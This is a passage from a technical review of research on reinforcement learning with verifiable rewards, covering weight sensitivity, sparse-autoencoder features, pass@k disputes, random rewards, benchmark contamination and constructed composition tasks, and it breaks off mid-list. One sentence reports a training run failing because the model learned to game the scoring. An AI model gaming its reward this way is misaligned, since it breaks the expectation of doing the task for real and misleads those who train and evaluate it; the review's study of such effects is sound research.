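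Zhang and colleagues also tested whether F_i predicts which weights matter. Before training, the 1% of weights with the highest F_i included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients. They then trained only the weights with the highest initial F_i. Training 0.1% of the weights gave 85% of the full run's improvement on MATH-500, and training 5% gave 99%. Random sets of the same size did much worse. These results suggest that a small part of the network can carry most of the improvement, and they are stronger evidence for this than the earlier subnetwork experiment because Zhang and colleagues chose the weights before training.

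The limit applies to the average gradient at one moment, not to how far a weight moves over a training run. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's typical size, so a weight with tiny gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the optimizer and the noise in the gradients.

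The Fisher account also seems to conflict with the three-gate theory. Zhu and colleagues say that updates favour directions that have little effect on the outputs, whereas Zhang and colleagues find that most of the useful learning happens in high-sensitivity weights. They could both be right if many insensitive weights drift without much effect while a few sensitive ones produce most of the improvement. The two papers also measured different things. Zhu and colleagues looked at where stored weights changed, using principal weights as a proxy for sensitivity, while Zhang and colleagues estimated sensitivity directly but looked at gradients and at which weights were enough for learning.

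### Weight distance as a guide to behaviour

If a few sensitive weights matter much more than the rest, the total change in weights should be a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Consistent with this, weight changes predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did in Shenfeld and colleagues' toy task. The sum of the absolute weight changes was the worst predictor, explaining 34% of the variation in forgetting, while a measure that gave sensitive weights more influence explained 58%.

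Limiting how many weights may change does not directly limit how much a model's behaviour can change. Training only 0.1% of the weights can produce most of the improvement from RLVR, and a float32 run can change nearly every weight yet perform no differently from one that changes few of them.

### Formatting and arithmetic features

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to look for changes in what a network computes. This second, smaller network learns to rebuild a model's internal activations by adding together a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and many features are active mainly on a recognisable kind of text, such as units of measurement or the start of a paragraph.

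In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked 12,288 features in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct over 600 steps of GRPO. They trained a single autoencoder on activations from the starting model and all its later checkpoints. Separately trained autoencoders produce different dictionaries, which makes it hard to follow a feature through training.

Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change near the output was over four times the largest change in the early layers. The features that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps. Those that weakened responded to details such as units and the people or objects in a problem.

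Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the starting model's activations as it wrote its answers, a method called steering. They scored each answer in two ways, since the training reward required a correct answer inside a particular tag or box:

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
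| Starting model with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Trained model | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

According to their abstract, steering recovers about 80% of the performance gain, and in this test the steered model slightly outperformed the trained one. But most of the gain was in formatting, and the differences in the middle column are small enough to be due to chance. The experiment shows that a few features can control how the model presents its answer, but gives little evidence that they can reproduce an improvement in reasoning.

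Longer training improved reasoning somewhat. Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps without lowering the learning rate, and accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, rose from 30.0% for the starting model to 40.8%. In the original run, about 86% of the feature strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, mostly in formatting features.

They also found a small group of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing them from a trained model reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features changed it by less than one point. Yet holding the arithmetic features at a fixed strength in the starting model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. The arithmetic features stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded in the starting model. RLVR may therefore teach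 a model to keep using a computation it already has, an effect that holding features at a fixed strength can't easily imitate.

The autoencoder did not capture just over half the variation in the activations, so a large change could go unnoticed. The main measurements also come from the last token of the question, before the model has started to reason.

### Features that emerge on hard problems

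A different autoencoder study points to a larger internal change. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* trained models on easy, medium or hard problems, where the hard problems were those the starting model had failed in all eight attempts. It counted the features that became more closely tied to words typical of reasoning under only one of the three kinds of training. It found 5 for easy problems, 4 for medium and 35 for hard.

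The paper describes the hard-problem features as qualitatively new, which conflicts with the view that RLVR only strengthens what is already there. The counts can't show which view is right, because they include any feature whose link to reasoning words rises strongly during training, even if it was already active in the starting model. The dictionary also came from a model that had finished RLVR, so it may describe the starting model less well.

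More emerging features did not mean better reasoning. Training on only the hard problems gave 65.0% on MATH-500, compared with 72.2% for training on all the problems. It often weakened existing reasoning features and strengthened features for superficial details, such as the letters that label points in a geometry diagram. In runs that trained on a single problem, a representative hard problem reached a high reward only with a much larger KL divergence than the easy and medium examples. Some rewarded answers were guesses, including a bare "40" for a geometry problem that required several steps, so the larger internal change may partly reflect the model learning from lucky answers.

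### Stable representations of errors

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested whether RLVR improves a model's internal recognition of mistakes. They took correct solutions to school maths problems, inserted an arithmetic error into an early step and let the model continue. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to detect the error.

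Researchers tested probes on 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. For one type of error, the probe's score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, with no trend across checkpoints. Results for two other types of error were similarly flat. Another probe, used to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 on the final answer token but close to chance on the reasoning steps. The method could therefore detect a change from training, but it found one only at the answer.

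This fits the evidence that RLVR mainly affects how a model presents its answer, but accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3% over the 13 checkpoints, so there was little improvement to explain. The first checkpoint came after 200 steps of RLVR, with no measurement from before training. If features change as early as they did in Du and colleagues' run, most of the change would already have happened by then. In some layers the probe scored about 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement.

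Bangera and Gupta describe a comparison that does include base models, Venhoff and colleagues' *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). It used sparse autoencoders and steering to show that models have internal directions for reasoning before post-training, which mainly teaches them when to use those directions. Du and colleagues' arithmetic features fit this account well, since the starting model had them but they faded.

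The main evidence that reinforcement learning creates new features comes from training on hard problems. Studies may disagree because their training data differ, since a run made up mostly of problems the model can sometimes solve puts little pressure on it to develop new features. They may also define "new" differently. If a direction is present in the base model but almost never active, one method could classify it as an existing feature and another as an emerging one.

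## Repeated sampling: could the base model already solve the problems?

With hundreds of tries, a base model can usually solve nearly all the problems that its RLVR-trained version solves, and often a few more. This suggests that RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. The evidence is weaker on maths tests with short numerical answers, because a model can guess those answers or remember them from pre-training.

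### How pass@k works

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its pass@k, or chance of at least one success in k tries, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. At one success in 10,000 tries, pass@256 is only 2.5%.

Researchers don't know p, so they sample n answers, count the c correct ones and use the estimator

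$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n without replacement are all wrong. With two correct answers out of eight, the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. This estimator is unbiased for any k up to n. Putting p = 2/8 into the first formula instead would give 68%, and that method underestimates pass@4 on average.

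A model's score on a test is its average pass@k over the problems, so which of two models scores higher can depend on k. Suppose a base model solves half the problems 10% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first half 90% of the time and never solves the second half. Its pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. The base model overtakes the trained model at about k = 18.

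### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, in which they found such crossings in maths, coding and visual reasoning. Their maths comparisons used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7B to 32B parameters, while the coding and visual runs started from models that had already been fine-tuned. They sampled 128 answers per problem on most of the larger tests and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two small sets of competition problems.

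The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

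| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 64.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the loss at k = 256 came after step 150, when pass@1 was still climbing on the training problems but had nearly levelled off on new ones. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from training for too long on a small set of problems. The narrowing also depends on the algorithm, since three of the five alternatives to GRPO scored 69.2% to 69.7% on new problems at k = 256, slightly above the base model. But none of the six algorithms added more than a few problems to the set the model could solve.

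Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The usual KL penalty does little to discourage a model from narrowing its range of answers, but that doesn't explain why coverage got worse. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's recovered only part of the lost coverage.

Yue and colleagues tested whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions by measuring their perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower values mean more predictable text. The trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the more predictable of the base model's own solutions. However, the test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 responses from each model. Because perplexity averages over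 tokens, a single unusual step may also have little effect on it. One token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only 1.4%.

Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from its much larger R1 model, scored well above its base at every k tested. This fits how the two methods work, because SFT can teach a model solutions it would almost never sample itself. But R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show how much of what the distilled model learned came from R1's RLVR training.

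### Finishing, reliability and reach

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, updated the comparison with twenty published RLVR models of 1.5B to 32B parameters. All started from models that could already reason at length, mostly through distillation. The study therefore measures what RLVR adds to a reasoning model and leaves out the earlier step from base model to reasoning model.

Yang's main concern is the limit on response length. An answer that runs out of tokens scores zero, so a model can improve its score just by finishing sooner. Yang divides each change in pass@1 into three parts:

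- Finishing is the gain from completing more answers within the limit.
- Reliability is the gain from being right more often once an answer is complete.
- Reach is the trained model's score on problems where the starting model completed all eight of its answers and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems where the reverse happened.

Leaving reach aside, suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 50% of those right, for a score of 30%. The trained model finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right, for a score of 49.5%. Of the 19.5-point gain, 16.5 points (0.30 × 0.55) come from finishing more answers and 3 points (0.60 × 0.05) come from greater reliability on finished answers.

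At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change on physics problems and MATH-500. The starting models could usually solve these problems when given more tokens. On problems where the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80% on the same problems.

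For sixteen of the trained models, the starting model nearly always finished within the limit used in training. At that limit, reliability added an average of 3.2 points on physics for these sixteen, and finishing added only 0.2. Reach averaged 0.3 points over all twenty models and never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four physics and maths tests.

Eight wrong answers are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 5% success rate fails eight times in a row 66% of the time. Yang therefore checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. For 121 of them, Yang drew 56 more answers from the starting model, which solved 87. In 22 of the other 34 cases, the trained model's lone success did not recur when both models answered again, and in nine the models' answers differed only in form. That left three real wins for the trained model,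 and Yang found two more by reading the remaining 23 cases without resampling.

Yang also looked for the decisive step in problems the starting model solved one to four times out of eight. Language models read the solutions and identified 26 such steps in the trained models' answers. All 26 also appeared in the starting models' samples. In 17 cases, the starting model took the right step in its wrong answers but did not carry it out correctly.

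These results depend partly on the definition of reach. If a starting model never solved a problem but left at least one of its eight answers unfinished, Yang counts the gain as changed behaviour. Such problems account for about a tenth of the gain where the starting model usually finishes and a third where it doesn't. Counting them as unsolved would raise reach to 6.7 points for ProRL v2, which had an unusually long training run, but no other model would rise above 2 points. Reach is also a net figure, so a model that gained five problems and lost five others would score about zero.

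In a separate experiment, Yang tried to teach an 8B model physics it rarely used correctly. The training supplied the physical set-up of hard problems in five ways, including hints and a teacher's full solutions. One attempt failed because the model learned to game the scoring. The other four changed the model's behaviour during training but did not clearly beat ordinary RLVR on new problems. Repeated training on 60 hard problems raised the model's solve rate on them from 10% to 28%, but did not raise it on 293 other hard problems. The runs lasted at most sixty updates, so they are weak evidence about training at scale.

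### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.999^1024) of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. On average, it would "solve" 19 of the 30 problems in a year's AIME, as many as the trained 7B model did in Yue and colleagues' count. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a model that reasons poorly and gives varied answers can still gain a lot from a large k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) objects to pass@k for this reason, and *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32.

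Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection. They removed AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning and found a similar crossing on the remaining 18. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems that the base model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model had one for four of six. The curves also crossed on coding problems, which is stronger evidence because a random program almost never passes a full set of tests.

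The base model does not always overtake the trained model as k grows, even on tests where answers are hard to guess. *INFUSER* (2026), which introduces a self-training method, reports that a model trained from Qwen3-8B-Base stayed ahead of the base model up to k = 128 on four maths tests. On BBEH, a general reasoning test with a wide range of possible answers, the base model overtook the trained model at k = 4.

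Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if the chain of thought leading to it is also correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO-trained version, using an 8B reasoning model to judge each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 samples. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model found sound solutions within a few tries, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

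The AIME 2025 result is more persuasive because the problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. But it depends on the judge's accuracy. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand and found the same pattern whether they required one, most or all of its verdicts to be favourable. The judge could still be biased against the base model, for example by marking terse but valid solutions as incomplete.

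Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions use sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest use flawed reasoning, which does so 10% of the time. Sound solutions then have an average GRPO advantage of about +1.46, and flawed ones about −0.36. Keeping only the solutions with correct answers raises the share of sound reasoning from 20% to 69%. If these success rates stay the same, a second round of sampling and filtering raises it to 95%.

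In the paper's own training run, sound reasoning became more common among the correct answers. This is a real improvement, but it doesn't require reasoning that the base model lacked. The proof assumes that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Where that assumption is false, training can reinforce flawed reasoning.

### How many tries should count

Repeated failure can't prove that a model is unable to solve a problem, even one that it seems to have lost the ability to solve during training. Success is more informative, provided it isn't luck. Yue and colleagues accept that random text would eventually contain a correct solution, but point out that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 tries, which is few enough to be practical.

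However, repeated sampling that is practical on a benchmark may not be useful elsewhere. If a model is right once in 1,000 tries, its user needs about 1,000 answers and some way to recognize the correct one. A benchmark has an answer key, but for a new proof or a business decision, checking 1,000 candidates may be harder than doing the work. Majority voting won't help if a wrong answer is more common than the right one. For most purposes, a model that goes from 0.1% to 90% accuracy has gained a capability, even if researchers class it as elicited.

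Reliability also compounds over long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 70,000 tries, and its pass@1024 is 1.5%. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it completes the task 61% of the time. Sampling whole solutions would suggest that training added a new ability, although the base model could already do each step. On short problems, the same training could count as elicitation.

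### Random rewards

If RLVR mainly brings out existing abilities, it might need very little information from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several bad reward signals. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Answers matching the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
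| Answers matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| Answers picked by a coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer placed in a box | 13.8 points |

The effect mostly did not carry over to Llama and OLMo models, which improved little or got worse with random or incorrect rewards. It was also weak on AIME 2025, where rewards other than the correct ones changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

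Shao and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it can't run the code. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without code 28.0%. Random rewards increased the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. This increase can't explain the whole gain, because even if every answer had used code and been right 60.9% of the time, the gain would have been 11.5 points, about half of what they measured.

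It is also unclear how random rewards could favour any habit, since they push each token's probability up as often as down, and without clipping these pushes cancel on average. With a clipping range of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 stops rising at 0.6, but one at 0.85 would stop only at 1.02, which is above the maximum of 1. Clipping may therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that this bias is too small to teach anything useful, though it does make outputs less varied. They argue that stronger models suffer less from random rewards because fewer of their answers are wrong, and they report gains in Llama and QwQ models too.

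Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, understate how good the starting model was. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, gives the two disputed starting scores as 49.4% and 64.3%. Measured from the higher score, the gain was 6.5 points with random rewards and 14.2 with correct rewards. The comparison isn't exact because the higher score came from a different prompt, but any gain that comes only from learning to handle an awkward prompt isn't an improvement in maths ability.

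### Memorized test problems

Qwen2.5 had also probably seen many of the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. Llama3.1-8B reproduced the rest in 3.8% of cases. Neither model reproduced any of the LiveMathBench problems from May 2025, which came out after Qwen2.5.

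Such contamination can make a gain look like elicited reasoning when the base model had only memorized the answer. If the memorized answer appears in 1% of samples, the problem has a pass@256 of 92%, even if the model couldn't solve the same problem with different numbers. RLVR then makes the recall reliable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

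To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. The answers were long decimals, so the reward depended on how close the model's answer was to the correct one. Only accurate rewards gave steady improvement, and they lifted the model above the best of 16 samples from the same model before training. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the longer problems. Beating the best of 16 samples is a modest test of new ability, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct didn't pass it even with accurate rewards.

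Contamination may also distort measurements of how far a model moves. When Qwen was trained with correct rewards, the wording of its answers before and after training overlapped much more on MATH-500 (0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on the new arithmetic (0.19 to 0.23). The token-level KL divergence, D(starting‖trained), was also lower on MATH-500. The two tasks differ in other ways, but RLVR could seem to change a model less when the change is measured on a benchmark the model has memorized than on unfamiliar problems.

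But memorized problems can't explain every gain from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such gains on freshly generated arithmetic problems, using checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-2-7B. Early checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards, and later ones improved only with correct rewards. Random rewards began to produce large gains once the model entered mid-training, a final phase of pre-training on selected, more task-focused text.

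In one test, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pre-training and one from early mid-training, on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the responses came from the pre-training checkpoint, that checkpoint reached at most 9.5% accuracy in 16 runs, while the mid-training checkpoint reached 80% in its best run. But the mid-training checkpoint gained only 4.5 points on average, and picking its best run requires knowing which answers are correct, which random rewards don't indicate.

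The starting score poorly predicted what training could achieve. Two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. Shao and colleagues first suggested that random rewards bring out reasoning learned in pre-training, but in their 2026 revision they say that gains from random rewards need not reflect real improvements in capability. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, considers the cause unsettled because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

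## Constructed tasks that test for new abilities

In constructed tasks, RLVR can teach a model to combine skills in ways it almost never managed before. This seems to work only if the model already has the component skills and sometimes combines them correctly during training.

Contamination and lucky guesses make it hard to tell from public benchmarks what a model learned from RLVR. Researchers who invent a task know which parts the model has practised. They can also require answers that the model is very unlikely to guess, such as long strings of characters.

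### Learning to compose functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented 25 functions that transform a string and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring characters, and func_15 puts each character between « and ». So func_16 turns "aabb" into "ab", and func_15 turns "ab" into "«a»«b»". A Level 1 problem uses one function, a Level 2 problem applies a second function to the output of the first, and so on.

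Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned every function separately. It solved single-function problems with the definitions in the prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed. From then on it had to remember what each function did. In the second stage, the researchers trained it on one group of functions and tested it on another, so memorizing particular combinations wouldn't help. They compared GRPO, which rewarded only a correct final string, with rejection fine-tuning, which is SFT on solutions checked as correct.

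| Second-stage training | Accuracy on Level 2 | Accuracy on Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on Level 1 problems | below 25% | near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on Level 2 problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| GRPO on Level 2 problems | 64% | 27% |

GRPO on problems with at most two functions also raised accuracy on deeper ones, from about 5% to 30% on Level 3 and from 1% to 15% on Level 4, with smaller gains on Levels 5 and 6. The researchers then tested up to Level 8 with as many as 1,024 tries per problem. On Levels 1 and 2, the starting model caught up with the trained model as the number of tries grew, as it had on Yue and colleagues' benchmarks. On Level 5, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one try to about 25 points with 1,024.

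The kinds of mistakes also changed. In more than half of its failures on Level 3, the starting model ignored the composition entirely, for example by analysing only one function. After GRPO on Level 2, the model no longer did this, and most of its remaining errors were in working out a single function's output.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After GRPO on composed string functions, with no further Countdown training, it solved 35%. After GRPO on single string functions instead, it solved only about 20%. A model that had learned to compose string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

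The comparison with rejection fine-tuning leaves open which part of reinforcement learning matters. In Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry experiment, a method that trained only on the current model's correct answers behaved much like GRPO. Yuan and colleagues compared six rounds of rejection fine-tuning with hundreds of GRPO steps, so the difference may come from how often the model trains on fresh attempts, from learning from wrong answers, or both. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam and colleagues, 2026) gives Yuan and colleagues' result some independent support. The researchers pre-trained a transformer on chains of simple symbol-rewriting steps, so they knew everything it had seen. With rejection fine-tuning, the model improved early on and then levelled off. With reinforcement learning, it went on to solve problems that the pre-trained model rarely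 solved even with far more samples.

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, training made an existing ability more reliable at Levels 2 and 3. The starting model already solved many Level 2 problems within a large number of tries, and about 5% of its Level 3 answers were right. The case for a new ability is much stronger at Level 5, where the starting model still solved fewer problems than the trained model when given a thousand tries.

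### The arithmetic of long chains

The earlier 50-step example, in which greater reliability at each step made a nearly impossible task feasible, follows a general rule. If a solution has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability s, then

$$P(\text{whole solution correct}) = s^n$$

On a ten-step problem, raising the per-step success rate s from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the chance of solving the whole problem from 0.1% to 35%. At s = 0.5, a researcher who drew 128 samples would find a correct solution 12% of the time, and so would usually conclude that the model couldn't solve the problem.

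The change in outputs is small by comparison. Raising the success rate of one step from 50% to 90% takes at least 0.37 nats, so ten steps take about 3.7 nats per response. A model can therefore appear to gain a new ability while staying close to its starting model.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this account with four invented systems of algebra. In one, an element is three letters, each standing for a number from 0 to 25, and combining two elements means adding them letter by letter, wrapping from Z back to A, so ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB. The researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families for 100 steps of GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations.

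Before training, the models failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. Accuracy on whole expressions correlated strongly with the product of the accuracies on their separate steps (coefficients of 0.69 to 0.96).

Wang and colleagues regard this as the emergence of new capabilities, but failing 128 times is weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem. In their example, a model completes each of a problem's five steps 30% of the time, so it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. A thousand samples would include a correct solution about 91% of the time. A stricter standard would count an ability as new only if the base model could not show it within any practical number of tries. By that standard, training made an existing ability reliable.

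Although everyone can agree on the success rates before and after training, this dispute involves a factual question, which is whether combining steps is a separate skill. If it is, models that are good at every step should still fail on the chain. Otherwise, accuracy on a chain should be close to the product of the step accuracies even before training, and practising single steps should be enough to improve it.

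Yuan and colleagues' results fit the second description. After GRPO on single functions, their model was about 90% accurate on one function. Multiplying that accuracy across three functions gives 73%, but the model scored near zero. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, practising single steps did improve accuracy on the chains, although a strong correlation doesn't show that this accuracy equalled the product of the single-step accuracies.

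The tasks may explain the difference. An expression in one of the invented algebras repeats the same kind of operation, as in adding up a list of numbers, so the models probably already knew how to chain the steps. Llama must also have seen plenty of nested functions in pre-training, but Yuan and colleagues had just fine-tuned it on problems with only one function. That may have taught it to respond as if there were never more than one. If so, GRPO partly restored a habit that Llama had before the experiment began.

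### Why some successes are needed

Later results conflict on whether having the individual skills is enough for a model to learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (June 2026) gave models chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought large gains when the SFT data included some two-part chains, but none when the data contained only separate problems, even though the model had the individual skills. The paper describes this result as in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues.

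*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a likely explanation. Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. G adds three to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9, so 12345 becomes 42345. Each test problem combined two to four operations, including both F and G. A program checked every intermediate string, so a correct final answer reached by luck received no credit.

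Three small models learned F and G separately until they were almost perfect at each. None of them solved a single one of 150 composed test problems in 64 tries. Qu then ran 150 GRPO updates on these models, and on versions that had first seen 100 or 300 worked examples of compositions. The table gives single-try accuracy before and after GRPO:

| Model | No composition examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
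|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6% → 45% | 75% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0% → 0% | 5% → 31% | 19% → 87% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 48% | 55% → 98% | 96% → 99% |

Qu found that Gemma, which looks like an exception in the first column, had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries each before GRPO. If it solved each of those six only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts. This was apparently enough for it to start learning, presumably because a success on one problem also raised the chance of success on others.

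Yuan and colleagues trained on Level 2 problems, which their starting model sometimes solved, so GRPO had successes to reinforce. *Select and Improve* trained on chains of at least three parts, and its starting model, which had never seen a composition, may not have solved any of them. If so, the two results are compatible.

The theory of Barzilai and colleagues, in which training strengthens choices that make success more likely, helps to explain why a model can learn a lot from a few successes. On a Level 2 string problem, a model that ignores one of the functions will almost always fail, so nearly every success reinforces composing. Level 1 problems can't reinforce it because they have nothing to compose. However, the advantage of composing determines only the direction of learning, and a model still needs correct solutions to learn from. Applying both operations would also have made success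 far more likely for the two Qwen models without composition examples, but they apparently never sampled a correct solution.

Qu's experiment also shows how hard it is to establish which skills a model has. Some versions of the model were trained on G only within 300 composed examples. They scored 0% or 1% when asked to apply G by itself, so someone who tested only the separate skills would have predicted that GRPO would fail. But these versions occasionally used G correctly in a composition, and GRPO raised their accuracy on compositions to between 17% and 40%.

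### Controlling what the model saw in pre-training

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, went further and controlled all of pre-training. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems that each took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. A program checked each step of a solution as well as the answer. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems from different difficulty ranges and measured pass@128.

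On problems with 2 to 10 operations, GRPO improved single-try accuracy but not pass@128, whichever problems the model trained on. The pre-trained model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, a range that Zhang and colleagues call its "edge of competence". Training on these problems raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on them and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where it had been near zero. Training on easier or harder problems didn't produce the same gains.

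This could reconcile Yue and colleagues' results with Yuan and colleagues'. Maths and coding benchmarks overlap heavily with pre-training data, so RLVR may have little left to add at large k. The gain on problems with 15 to 20 operations is better evidence of a new ability than the gain on those with 11 to 14, which the model could already solve occasionally, though 128 tries is again a small number.

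Another experiment varied how much of the pre-training data came from a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. This data contained only the simplest problems, with two operations. GRPO then trained the model equally on both settings. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pre-training data or less, the model failed to transfer its reasoning to it. At 1%, the model learned to solve even problems with 20 operations in that setting.

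The 1% threshold may not hold for larger models. In this experiment, 1% is roughly 100 million tokens, which is a lot of practice with two-step problems. A model pre-trained on trillions of tokens might need a similar number of these tokens, which would be a far smaller share of its data.

Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of computing power between GRPO and mid-training, here ordinary next-token training on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Using both beat GRPO alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Giving GRPO 20% of the computing power produced the best single-try accuracy on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while giving it 80% worked better on those with 15 to 20. Supervised examples seem to be an efficient way to bring a kind of problem within a model's reach, and reinforcement learning can then extend the skill to longer problems.

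### A curriculum on competition maths

A curriculum can keep moving the training problems to the edge of what the model can do. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried this on real maths problems with five models of 7B or 8B parameters. They ran three rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Sample up to 256 answers to each training problem and record how many tries the model needs before its first success.
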